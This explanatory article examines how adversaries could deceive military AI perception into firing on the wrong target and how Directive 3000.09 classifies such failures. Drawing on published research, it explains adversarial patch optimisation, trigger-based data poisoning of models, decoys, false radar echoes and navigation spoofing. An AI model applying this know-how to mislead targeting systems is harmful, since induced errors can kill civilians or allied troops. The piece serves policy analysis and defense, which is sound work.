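# Deceiving military AI into firing on the wrong target, and whether the result counts as an accident

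## How machine perception leads to the use of force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to identify targets and threats in data from cameras, radar, infrared sensors and navigation receivers. Whether the software controls a weapon or only advises a person, the shot depends on what the sensors measured. An opponent can influence those measurements with, for instance, a painted pattern, a dummy vehicle or a counterfeit radio signal. Most deception in war is meant to help forces survive, as when an army hides its tanks or draws fire onto fake ones. But a deceiver (the side that tries to mislead the AI system) could also try to make the deployer (the side that uses it) fire on its own troops, an ally or civilians.

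In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, described a motive for deceiving military AI into firing on the wrong target. A country that hosts American forces might restrict their bases or overflights after an American weapon killed its people, which gives an adversary a reason to trigger such a killing. Gallego cited no case of this and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger. If it did happen, people would disagree about whether to call it an accident or an enemy attack. Much of that disagreement depends on how software gets from a signal to a shot, and where a deceiver can interfere in that process.

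### From signal to shot

A drone that films a road to find truck-mounted missile launchers records each frame as a grid of pixel values. A radar would instead supply echoes, whose delay gives distance and whose change in frequency gives speed, and an infrared sensor would supply a map of heat. In the first step, detection, the software separates a patch of the image that contains an object from the background. In the second, classification, it assigns the patch to one of the categories that the model learned from training examples, such as launcher, bus or van. Many detectors do both in a single pass.

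Each result carries a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the patch matches the category. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the developers have checked the scores against known outcomes, and only for scenes like the ones they checked.

The system then reports a detection only if the score exceeds a threshold, so objects that score lower never reach the operator's screen. Next, the software links detections from successive frames into a track, an estimate of where one object is and where it is heading. An error that lasts a single frame usually disappears at this step. A persistent error, like the one a good dummy produces, gets through, and the steady track may even make it more convincing.

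The software puts the track on a map by combining the object's direction and distance with the drone's own position, which often comes from satellite navigation. An error in the drone's position therefore shifts the reported location of every target. The process ends with either a recommendation to a person or an engagement, meaning that the weapon fires.

### Who selects the target

A decision-support system finds or ranks targets and recommends them to a person, who chooses among them. A separate weapon then fires. An error in the system's recommendation can therefore kill only if the person accepts it.

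The main American rules on the later stages are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and identify candidates, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot, and steer the munition in its last seconds. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous under this definition. Its seeker switches on near the target and homes on what it detects inside the area it can scan, which the Department calls the acquisition basket. Operators rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the basket holds only the targets they selected. If the basket also holds a decoy (an object or emitter made to resemble a real target to a sensor), the seeker can mistake it for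 the target when it scans the scene again, even though the operator chose correctly.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these systems are operator-supervised, which means a person can step in and stop them. The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks by firing at materiel, such as incoming missiles. In such attacks, a supervisor has very little time to notice a mistake.

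Under the Department's definition, the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how specifically the operator selects the target. An operator who orders an attack on one particular formation of tanks has selected a specific target group, but one who orders an attack on a particular *model* of tank has not, because a type of target is too general. In the second case, the classifier determines which vehicles are hit, so deceiving the classifier can change which ones are hit.

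Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the definitions over replacing them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets seems to fall largely outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is strong for induced errors, because the same fake launcher can fool the same model whether its output goes to a missile or a staff officer.

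### What a threshold can and cannot do

Perception software makes two kinds of mistakes. In a false positive, it reports a target or threat that is not there, or labels a harmless object as one. In a false negative, it misses a real target or labels it harmless. Raising the score required to report a target generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. In an invented example, a drone films eight vehicles, four of them launchers, and the software scores each one for the category "launcher".

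| Vehicle | Score | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher A | 0.95 | correct report | correct report | correct report |
| Launcher B | 0.85 | correct report | correct report | correct report |
| Crane truck | 0.75 | false positive | false positive | no report |
| Launcher C | 0.70 | correct report | correct report | false negative |
| Fuel tanker | 0.55 | false positive | false positive | no report |
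| Bus | 0.45 | false positive | no report | no report |
| Launcher D | 0.40 | correct report | false negative | false negative |
| Van | 0.10 | no report | no report | no report |
| **False positives / false negatives** | | **3 / 0** | **2 / 1** | **0 / 2** |

No threshold classifies all eight correctly, because the crane truck scores higher than Launcher C. Only a better model or a better sensor would separate the two groups of scores. Without one, the deployer has to decide which mistake is worse. On a ship that a missile could hit within seconds, a missed threat may kill the crew, which favors a low threshold. A high threshold is better suited to a search for launchers in a busy town. The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its directive, which calls for reducing the risk of wrong engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and so rules out eliminating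 the risk by never firing.

The example overstates the system's reliability because half of the vehicles in it are launchers. Suppose instead that 10 launchers move among 10,000 other vehicles, and that the system detects nine of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. Even if nobody tries to deceive the system, the operator receives nine correct reports and 100 false ones.

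Developers choose a threshold using scores from tests, but a deceiver can change the scores that objects receive afterward. If some marking or covering raises the van in the table from 0.10 to 0.90, the van clears all three thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would exclude the van but would also miss three of the four launchers. Flagging the van is then an induced error, a machine's mistake that an opponent caused by shaping what the machine senses or learned from. Flagging the crane truck is a spontaneous error, because nobody arranged its high score, but the operator's screen shows both vehicles the same way, as a box with a number beside it.

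### Four things a deceiver can do to the picture

Induced errors differ in their effect on the deployer's picture of the battlefield, and the effect largely determines who is in danger.

A deceiver can hide a real target, such as a vehicle. Camouflage blends the target into its background, while an adversarial pattern, which is a marking computed to make a trained model err, pushes the model's score below the threshold. The result is a false negative, which usually benefits the people in the hidden vehicle. Hiding can still lead to deaths on the deployer's side if the hidden object is an incoming missile, but the enemy's weapon causes those deaths while the deployer's own weapon does not fire.

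Hiding people from a sensor can sometimes endanger them. Before a strike, software or staff may look for bystanders near the target. If the sensor can't detect them, the deployer may fire at a genuine target and kill civilians it would otherwise have spared. Concealing a protective marking or suppressing a "friend" signal is similarly dangerous, because the object remains visible but the evidence that it is off limits does not.

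A deceiver can also create a target where none exists, with a dummy launcher or false radar echoes. This usually wastes the shooter's ammunition and reveals its position, which is why armies have long considered dummies worth building. It can also endanger third parties, depending on where the weapon lands. A munition aimed at a fake launcher beside a block of flats will explode close to the residents, and an interceptor fired at a phantom aircraft will fall back to the ground, where it may hit people.

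Relabelling is the most direct route to an unintended engagement. The system detects a real object, but the classifier puts it in the wrong category, for example by labelling a bus as a launcher or a friendly vehicle as an enemy one. Nothing else in the chain needs to go wrong for the weapon to hit that object, since its track and coordinates are accurate.

An attacker can also falsify the apparent position of an object or the position that a weapon or drone computes for itself. Spoofing can do this to satellite navigation by sending a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real, whereas jamming only drowns out the real signal. A false position can cause a weapon to strike the wrong place even when the decision to attack a legitimate target was correct, and checking the target's identity more carefully will not reveal the error.

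Creating, relabelling and moving all bring force to a place that would not have been hit without the deception. They are harder than hiding, which only requires breaking the chain at one point. To cause a wrong shot, the false object has to score above the threshold, hold a steady track, fall in a category that the deployer is willing to attack, and pass any checks before firing. The deceiver may also have little control over who is hit. An opponent that only wants to save its tanks can cause a civilian death without intending to.

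### Corrupting the model beforehand

All of these methods work while the system is in use. The deceiver changes what reaches the sensor but leaves the model as its developers built and tested it. The effect normally ends when the dummy or the signal is gone, and data from a different sensor may contradict the false reading.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the training data, for example by adding images with wrong labels, so that the finished model makes errors. Crude poisoning makes the model less accurate overall, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting that. Subtler poisoning causes errors only when an image contains a trigger, a visual feature that the corrupted examples share. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it in their test images, so good results are little evidence that the model has not been poisoned this way. Every copy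 of a poisoned model has the same flaw.

Unlike a soldier with a tarpaulin, a poisoner needs access to the training data months or years ahead. How hard that is depends on where the data comes from. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the national security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI, which may rest on training data that no military has vetted. Poisoned examples could also come through data collected in the field. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that the algorithms in AI-enabled weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Quick retraining helps a deployer correct an induced error once somebody has found it, but it could also add scenes that an enemy staged for the sensors to the next round of training data.

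### "Failure" and "unintended engagement" in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". The definition lists possible causes, including human error, malfunctions, software coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain (the entry closest to data poisoning), jamming, spoofing, decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions".

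A missile that homes on a decoy has therefore failed, in the Department's sense, even if every component worked to specification. Under the definition, a failure is a difference between what the deployer wanted and what the system did, regardless of who caused it. This affects how AI incidents are counted. The approach dates from the first version of the directive, in 2012, from which the Federation of American Scientists quoted a very similar list of causes. The White House groups causes in the same way in NSPM-11, where "AI incident response" covers intentional and unintentional degradation, technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks.

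The directive defines an unintended engagement as an attack by American forces on people or things that their commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of the operation. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The wording is clear enough when a weapon veers off to the wrong place, but less clear when an object is mislabelled. A commander who sees a bus marked as a launcher and orders a strike on it did, in one sense, intend to hit that object. The more natural reading is that the commander meant to hit a launcher and hit a bus by mistake, which makes the engagement unintended. The narrower reading would exclude many deaths that follow from bad advice by a decision-support system.

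Because the Department counts enemy action as a cause of failure, it also requires its developers to prepare for it. Weapons must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and those with AI must be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the expected countermeasures change substantially, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The Department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly it applies these rules.

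President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, giving the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordering annual reviews after that. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) A week later Gallego asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against adversarial manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still dated the last update to January 2023. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so a newer text may already have replaced the January 2023 definitions, which are the latest confirmed ones.

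## Patterns that make image recognition err

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to be resilient to adversarial attacks. Most research on such attacks concerns image recognition, and the type most relevant to a battlefield uses a pattern that someone can print or paint and place in a camera's view. For example, a person can still recognize a car with a garish sticker on its roof, but a model may miss the car or, less often, detect an object that isn't there.

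### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until pictures of cars score high for "car" and other pictures score low. The model can use anything that separates the two groups, including things a person wouldn't count as part of a car. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found evidence that a detector for cars seen from above relied on the cars' surroundings as well as on the cars. When they pasted patterned strips around the cars in an image, without altering the cars, the detector's scores for the cars fell by 86 per cent on average. Random strips in the same places cut the scores by only 21 per cent.

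Another cause is the large number of inputs. A color image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. A simplified model might multiply each of them by a weight of 0.0005 or −0.0005, add up the results and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose someone changes every number by a hundredth of its range, each in the direction that raises the total. No single change is visible, but together they add about 6 to the total, which raises a score of 0.05 to 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, attribute adversarial errors to "excessive linearity", which means that networks add up small changes in much this way.

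The confidence score does not reveal the error, because the software computes it from the same total. A large total produces high confidence even when a misleading pattern caused it.

### The search for a pattern

Finding such a change is like training in reverse. Let x be the image, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights to make the loss small. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to make the loss large:

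> maximize L( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ in Δ

Here δ is the change to the image and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker can make. In early experiments, Δ contained tiny changes to every pixel. Making those changes requires access to the image file, and an enemy who has broken into the deployer's network to get it could do more damage in other ways. For a printed patch, Δ contains changes of any size inside one small region and none outside it.

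An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker then adjusts the pixels slightly accordingly, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times.

The search above accepts any wrong answer, so researchers call it untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a false label z and makes the loss for that label small:

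> minimize L( f(x + δ), z ) over all δ in Δ

A pattern computed for one image often fails in front of a camera, because a shift of viewpoint or some camera noise is enough to undo it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimizing the average result over many simulated views, a method they called Expectation Over Transformation:

> maximize E[ L( f(g(x, δ)), y ) ] over all δ in Δ

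The function g renders the object with the pattern on it, each time from a random angle and distance and in random light. E is the average over those renderings. The targeted version instead minimizes the average loss for z.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the false label. A team from MIT computed a surface texture for a 3D-printed turtle that made an image classifier label it a rifle in most views, but not all, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). So a physical object can produce a chosen false label, even that of a weapon, from many angles. But the conditions were favorable because the team had the model and controlled the turtle's whole surface, and the classifier only had to label a picture, without first finding the object in it.

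A pattern optimised by averaging over many views fools a model less often than one fitted to a single image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested both kinds on simulated aerial images, against a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. Printable decals fitted to one image at a time defeated the model in all 24 test images, while a single decal that had to work for every vehicle, height and position defeated it in 42 per cent of them.

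### Hiding an object and inventing one

A pattern can hide an object from an image recognition system, make the system detect an object that isn't there, or make it mislabel a real one, which *TPatch* (2024) calls altering. Researchers have tested hiding much more than the other two.

Na and colleagues tried all three on the same detector, in a mock-up of an unstaffed shop. They placed printed patches among snacks and fruit on a shelf and counted the video frames in which each patch had its intended effect. They also pasted patches into images digitally. The table shows the patches' success rates for snacks, in per cent.

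| Goal | Random noise, on screen | Known model, on screen | Unknown model, on screen | Known model, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 34 | 91 | 50 | 69 |
| Create a chosen object | 0.3 | 33–35 | about 1 | 24 |
| Relabel as a chosen object | 0.1 | 18 | about 0.5 | 10 |

The differences follow from how a detector works. For each candidate box in the image, it computes one score for whether any object is there and another for how well each category fits, then multiplies them. A pattern can hide an object by lowering either score, but to make the detector report an object that isn't there, it has to raise both in the same place for one particular category. Relabelling an object is harder still because the first score must stay high while the true category's score falls and the chosen category's score rises from near zero past the threshold. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial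 Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) points out that an untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because any wrong answer will do.

Many of the relabelling patches that failed in the shop still hid the object. If a patch meant to make a bus pass for a launcher failed this way, the bus would disappear from the operator's screen and nobody would fire at it.

The patches' success varied widely by category. On screen, they made the detector report the most vulnerable snack in 79 per cent of cases and the most vulnerable fruit in all cases, but in the printed tests the detector never reported some categories. A deceiver would therefore need to know whether "launcher" is an easy category to fake in the deployer's model. False objects also tended to be the wrong size. When a patch lay on the background, the detector drew a box only about as large as the patch, so a system with distance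 data could reject a launcher that measured one metre long.

Na and colleagues also noticed that patches designed to create false detections or change an object's label tend to take on the colors and shape of the object they imitate. They cite earlier patches that came to look like zebras, birds and airplanes. A pattern that makes a detector report an aircraft may therefore resemble a crude picture of an aircraft, which is close to an ordinary decoy.

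### Models that the deceiver has never seen

A pattern computed on one model often fools another, because models trained on similar images depend on similar features. Researchers call this transfer. Na and colleagues computed patches on one detector and tried them on a different one (the "unknown model" column in the table). Hiding objects still worked half the time, although random noise alone hid a third of them. Creating and relabelling objects almost stopped working.

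Attackers can improve their results by training a substitute model on the outputs of the model they want to attack. But an enemy can rarely send test images to a targeting system and read the answers, unless it has captured one. The attack may be easier if the deployer adapted a public model, as the White House wants the national security agencies to do. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) simulated that case in *ARMOR*. They used a downloadable car detector to compute a patch that hides cars, then tested the patch on a copy of the detector that the defender had trained further on its own images. The copy's average confidence score for cars fell from 0.96 to 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.50. The extra training had improved the model's performance on ordinary images but left most of the inherited weakness.

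### Tests on vehicles seen from above

Shrestha and colleagues designed roof decals two metres across for vehicles in a simulated city. They tested them on four detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel. As a control, they put an ordinary design of the same size on the same roofs. The best decals hid vehicles from the detectors in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, but the ordinary design did so in 1 to 5 per cent, so the adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Results for the segmentation models varied widely. One missed 77 per cent of the vehicles with a decal, compared with 17 per cent of those with the control, while another missed about 2 per cent with a decal.

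Height and angle made the most difference. With the camera almost directly overhead, a decal succeeded against one segmentation model in 69 per cent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up and in 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Success falls because the decal loses resolution. It spans about 36 pixels at the scale it was designed for, but the same camera records only 18 from twice the corresponding height, and neighboring colors blur together.

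The team measured the colors its printer could produce and found them 46 per cent less vivid than the colors the software had assumed. Restricting the decal to printable colors made it weaker against some models but stronger against others.

The researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. None of the 21 photographs in that range fooled the detector. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13 per cent, above the 12 per cent in the matching simulation, so the test can't show that printing made the decal less effective. The researchers make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

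Woo and Lee report far stronger effects against YOLOv3, an older detector, assuming the attacker has its weights. On screen, a roof patch cut the detector's average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections, from 56 to 6 per cent, while a random patch cut it to 20 per cent. Printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, seen from a height of some 40 metres, lowered the scores of real cars to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal, even when the cars were moving. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score about 0.2 or 0.3, and the detector would no longer mark it. From a drone at 60 metres, scores were 21 to 75 per cent of normal. Strips around the car lowered the score most on screen, but once printed they worked less well than the roof patches. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint misalign the strips, whereas a roof patch moves with the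 car.

These printed results may not be new. Woo and Lee's table of them cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), one of the first demonstrations of its kind, and the two papers may describe the same footage. Wang and colleagues follow Du's set-up too. In their test, a printed patch on a car roof lowered an undefended YOLOv3's confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. The most impressive printed results thus come from very few places and a single old detector. Wang and colleagues also tested motion blur, using palm-sized pull-back toy cars, and the detector's confidence still fell from 0.92 to 0.11.

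Shrestha and colleagues found much less effect on detectors than the others did, and the reason is unclear. The experiments used different detectors, patch designs and measures of success. The control may explain part of the difference, since a random patch alone produced much of the effect in Woo and Lee's experiment.

Other researchers cover the whole vehicle instead of the roof. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a camouflaged model car, 18 centimetres long, in front of projected street and aerial scenes. The detector missed it in every physical sample, but there were few samples. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also uses scale models (1:24) for its physical tests. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) comes closest to military practice,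 with patterns built from a fixed palette like that of real camouflage, but it expressly makes no claim that they work outside the computer. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) tried to hide aircraft from aerial detectors. All of these patterns are meant to make a detector miss something, not to make it mistake a harmless vehicle for a target.

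### RAND's assessment of feasibility

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that advises the military, examined whether an enemy could use such patterns in practice (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*). They had a drone film a Jeep, with and without printed patches, from heights of up to 400 feet. On screen, the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero in all three models tested. The printed patches stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers argued that a patch would have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied, and that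 an enemy often had cheaper and better options.

The team found that keeping a model secret gave little protection. In a test on small images, an attacker with full knowledge of a model cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 per cent. However, these attacks changed every pixel digitally, which a printed patch cannot do.

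RAND also looked at radar images, though only in simulation. Small metal reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a detector's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining on images with reflectors raised precision back to 56 per cent, so the trick would work only until the deployer noticed it and retrained the detector.

A detector that misses a patched vehicle in one video frame will probably miss it in the next, because the patch looks almost the same in both. This weakens the report's argument that even if a patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. The team's calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent.

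The newer experiments support RAND's main point that patterns fail with distance, but they suggest that the limit is farther out. If a roof patch works from 40 to 60 metres, RAND's 30-metre limit applied only to its own cameras and patches. The newer tests also make it more plausible than RAND believed that a pattern could work on a moving car. Their distances are still far shorter than those of high-altitude surveillance. However, a small attack drone comes within tens of metres of its target, so a pattern that had no effect on the aircraft that found the vehicle might still affect the drone's camera during its final approach.

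RAND's reassurance covers only missed targets, because the team deliberately left false positives for later work. The results from the mock shop suggest that making a model detect a target that isn't there would be harder than hiding a real one, particularly if the model is unknown to the attacker, but results for snacks on a shelf may not hold for vehicles in a battle. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) compared earlier attacks and found none in which a patch on an object made a detector relabel it, from various positions, both on screen and in the physical world. The patch in that paper was an attempt to do so.

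These experiments, before and after RAND's, used research models, most of them public. None attacked a fielded military system or ended with a weapon firing. An armed force that had run such a test on its own weapons would have good reason to keep the result secret, so the lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence that one is impossible.

### Defenses and what they cost

The most direct defense is adversarial training. Developers compute attacks on their own model, add the resulting images to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat. The model becomes more resistant to such attacks but often less accurate otherwise. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20 per cent on normal images, and a 36 per cent drop in average precision for one version built for detectors. The method also needs a lot of data. When the team tried it with fewer than 800 labelled street images,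 training became unstable and the results were bad in every setting. A military unit new to a theater may have no more images than that.

A second approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program to find suspicious regions in each image and cover them before the detector runs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one of the best of these programs found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch the program had covered. Wang and colleagues suspect that a patch looks normal when it is smooth or appears in a cluttered place such as a construction site. Even finding the patch may not be enough. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues in which accuracy at locating patches did not reliably predict whether a defense worked.

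Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee that no patch within stated limits can change the result. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) offers detectors such a guarantee against patches that hide objects, but not against patches that create false targets. Wang and colleagues add that the guarantee fails when there are several patches or a large one. Another certified method, randomized smoothing, runs the detector on thousands of noisy copies of each frame and combines the outputs, which is impractical for live video.

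Wang and colleagues' own defense needs fewer resources. During training they black out everything except the cars and put patches of random noise on them, so that the model has to depend on the cars and learns to tolerate a patch. Against the printed patch, the defended detector's confidence stayed at 0.75, compared with 0.38 for one given only the extra training. The strongest patch made by an attacker who knew the defense lowered average confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold, although the other defenses in the comparison fell to 0.30 or less. The defended model also did worse in ordinary use, scoring 0.65 on blurred toy cars without any patch, while the others scored above 0.9.

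An intermediate version of this defense, trained only on images with blacked-out backgrounds, resisted hiding patches much better but began to report cars where there were none, an error that could lead to a wrong shot. Its average precision on clean images fell from 1.00 to 0.64. The team had to mix the original images back in to remove the false positives. A developer who checked only how well the model found hidden cars would have missed the problem.

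## Decoys and false radar and navigation signals

A decoy gives a sensor roughly the measurements that a real target would. Such measurements normally do come from a real target, so the software, and often the person using it, mistakes the decoy for one. The deceiver needs to know what the sensor measures but almost nothing about the model, whereas an adversarial pattern has to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. A dummy tank also becomes more convincing at a distance, as its details blur, but a printed adversarial pattern stops working once the camera can't resolve it.

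### Copying what a sensor measures

Ryan and Singer (2025) point out in *The Future of Deception in War* that every piece of military hardware has several signatures. A tank has a shape, gives off heat and noise, and reflects radio waves. A decoy reproduces one or more of these. An inflatable or wooden dummy with the right outline may be enough to fool an ordinary camera. An infrared camera measures heat, so the dummy also needs a warm spot where a real vehicle has its engine. Decoys can also imitate sound. Before a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices.

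A radar measures the energy that comes back to it, and a small foam drone returns very little. Russia's cheap decoy drones, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, make up for this with a Luneburg lens. This is a ball whose material bends radio waves more strongly toward its center, so that a wave from the front converges on a single point at the back. A metal coating there reflects the wave toward the radar that sent it. The strength of an echo is usually expressed as an area, the radar cross-section σ. For an ideal lens of radius r and a radar of wavelength λ:

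> σ = 4π³r⁴ / λ²

A lens with a radius of 10 centimetres has a radar cross-section of about 14 square metres at a radar wavelength of 3 centimetres. A plain metal ball of the same size has only 0.03 square metres, because it scatters most of the energy away from the radar. Makeshift lenses fall short of this ideal figure, but a decoy only has to match the radar cross-section of a fairly small armed drone.

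Ukrainian military intelligence published pictures of such a lens in Parodiya wreckage, and *Inside Russia's Parodiya Decoy Drone*, by Litnarovych and Frolova, reproduces them. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso, the decoys also copy the delta wing and flight pattern of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. The flight pattern matters because radar measures speed and altitude as well as echo strength.

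The American ADM-160, a small jet-powered decoy that aircraft release in flight, uses electronics instead of a lens. It receives the radar's pulse and transmits a stronger copy, so it looks like a much larger aircraft. Unlike a lens, the electronics can vary the echo to imitate different aircraft.

### Radar targets with nothing there

A transmitter can also make a target appear in empty air. A radar calculates distance R from the time t that a pulse takes to go out and return, and speed v from the change in frequency Δf:

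> R = ct / 2  and  v = λΔf / 2

A device that records a radar pulse and sends back a copy after a 10-microsecond delay creates an echo that seems to come from 1.5 kilometres behind the device. If it also shifts the frequency by 20 kilohertz, a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength measures a speed of 300 metres per second, about the speed of a jet. Sending back several copies creates echoes that look like a formation of aircraft.

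Direction is harder to fake because the radar determines it from where its antenna is pointing, so false aircraft tend to line up behind the device sending the false signals. Many radars also vary their pulses unpredictably. The device can't copy a pulse it hasn't received yet, so it is difficult to make a false aircraft appear closer to the radar than the device itself. Chengdu M&S Electronics, a Chinese company, lists equipment for sale that generates false target signals, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*.

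### How navigation spoofing works

A satellite-navigation receiver also works by timing signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. From the delay, the receiver calculates a distance ρ to each satellite i:

> ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

In this equation, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the position of satellite i, and b is the error of the receiver's cheap clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

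Satellite navigation signals arrive weaker than the background noise, and a receiver can detect them only by searching for known codes. The codes of most civilian signals are public, so a spoofer can broadcast the same codes at higher power and with different timing. A receiver that accepts the false signals calculates the wrong position because the timing is wrong, even though it solves the equations correctly. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres.

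A simple spoofer with one antenna gives every receiver it captures the same false position. Its signals all travel the same distance to a given receiver, so they are delayed equally, and the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock. When dozens of ships or aircraft suddenly report the same position, spoofing is the likely reason.

Encryption prevents an opponent from composing new military signals, but the opponent can still record real ones and rebroadcast them. An antenna with several elements can also help by suppressing signals from a suspicious direction. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, gives 16-element antennas of this kind as one reason more Russian drones reached their targets. A drone can also check its satellite position against its motion sensors, which radio signals don't affect. The sensor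 readings drift over time, so this check detects a sudden jump in the satellite position more easily than a slow shift.

Navigation interference can send a weapon toward people neither side meant to hit. A person familiar with Russia's drone production told the Associated Press, for *Operation False Target* (2024), that there was a "huge risk" of a drone with an especially destructive warhead going off course and ending up in a residential area. Interference is also one suspected reason drones have strayed into the Baltic states.

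### Which part of the system makes the mistake

Only some of these methods deceive a learned model. Others deceive older signal processing, which uses equations that engineers wrote and no training data.

| Method | Where the first mistake occurs | What a learned model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | In the learned model | An accurate image of a real object with a marking |
| Dummy vehicle | In whatever identifies objects, whether a model or a person | An accurate image of a fake object |
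| Lens reflector | In the rule or model that infers the type of aircraft | An accurate measurement of a strong echo |
| Injected radar target | In the processing that turns pulses into distance and speed | A track of an aircraft that doesn't exist |
| Counterfeit navigation signal | In the navigation receiver | A real object with the wrong coordinates |

This affects which repairs can work. Retraining can teach a model to tell a dummy from a real vehicle if the sensor records some difference between them. In RAND's radar simulation, for example, retraining on images with metal reflectors restored almost all of the detector's precision. But training on pictures of launchers will not correct a false position from a navigation receiver. A model that analyzes raw radar signals might learn to detect small flaws in a copied pulse, but a model that receives only finished tracks cannot, because the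 tracks don't include those flaws.

The lens decoys work even against air defenses that don't use AI. Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, told the Associated Press that for air defenders an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. A human operator looking at that point has no more information than a classifier would.

### Decoys over Ukraine and Iran

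The Associated Press found that Russia planned its decoy campaign in late 2022 and began producing the decoys in 2024, at the Tatarstan factory that also builds its Shahed drones. Two experts told the agency that by November 2024, decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine.

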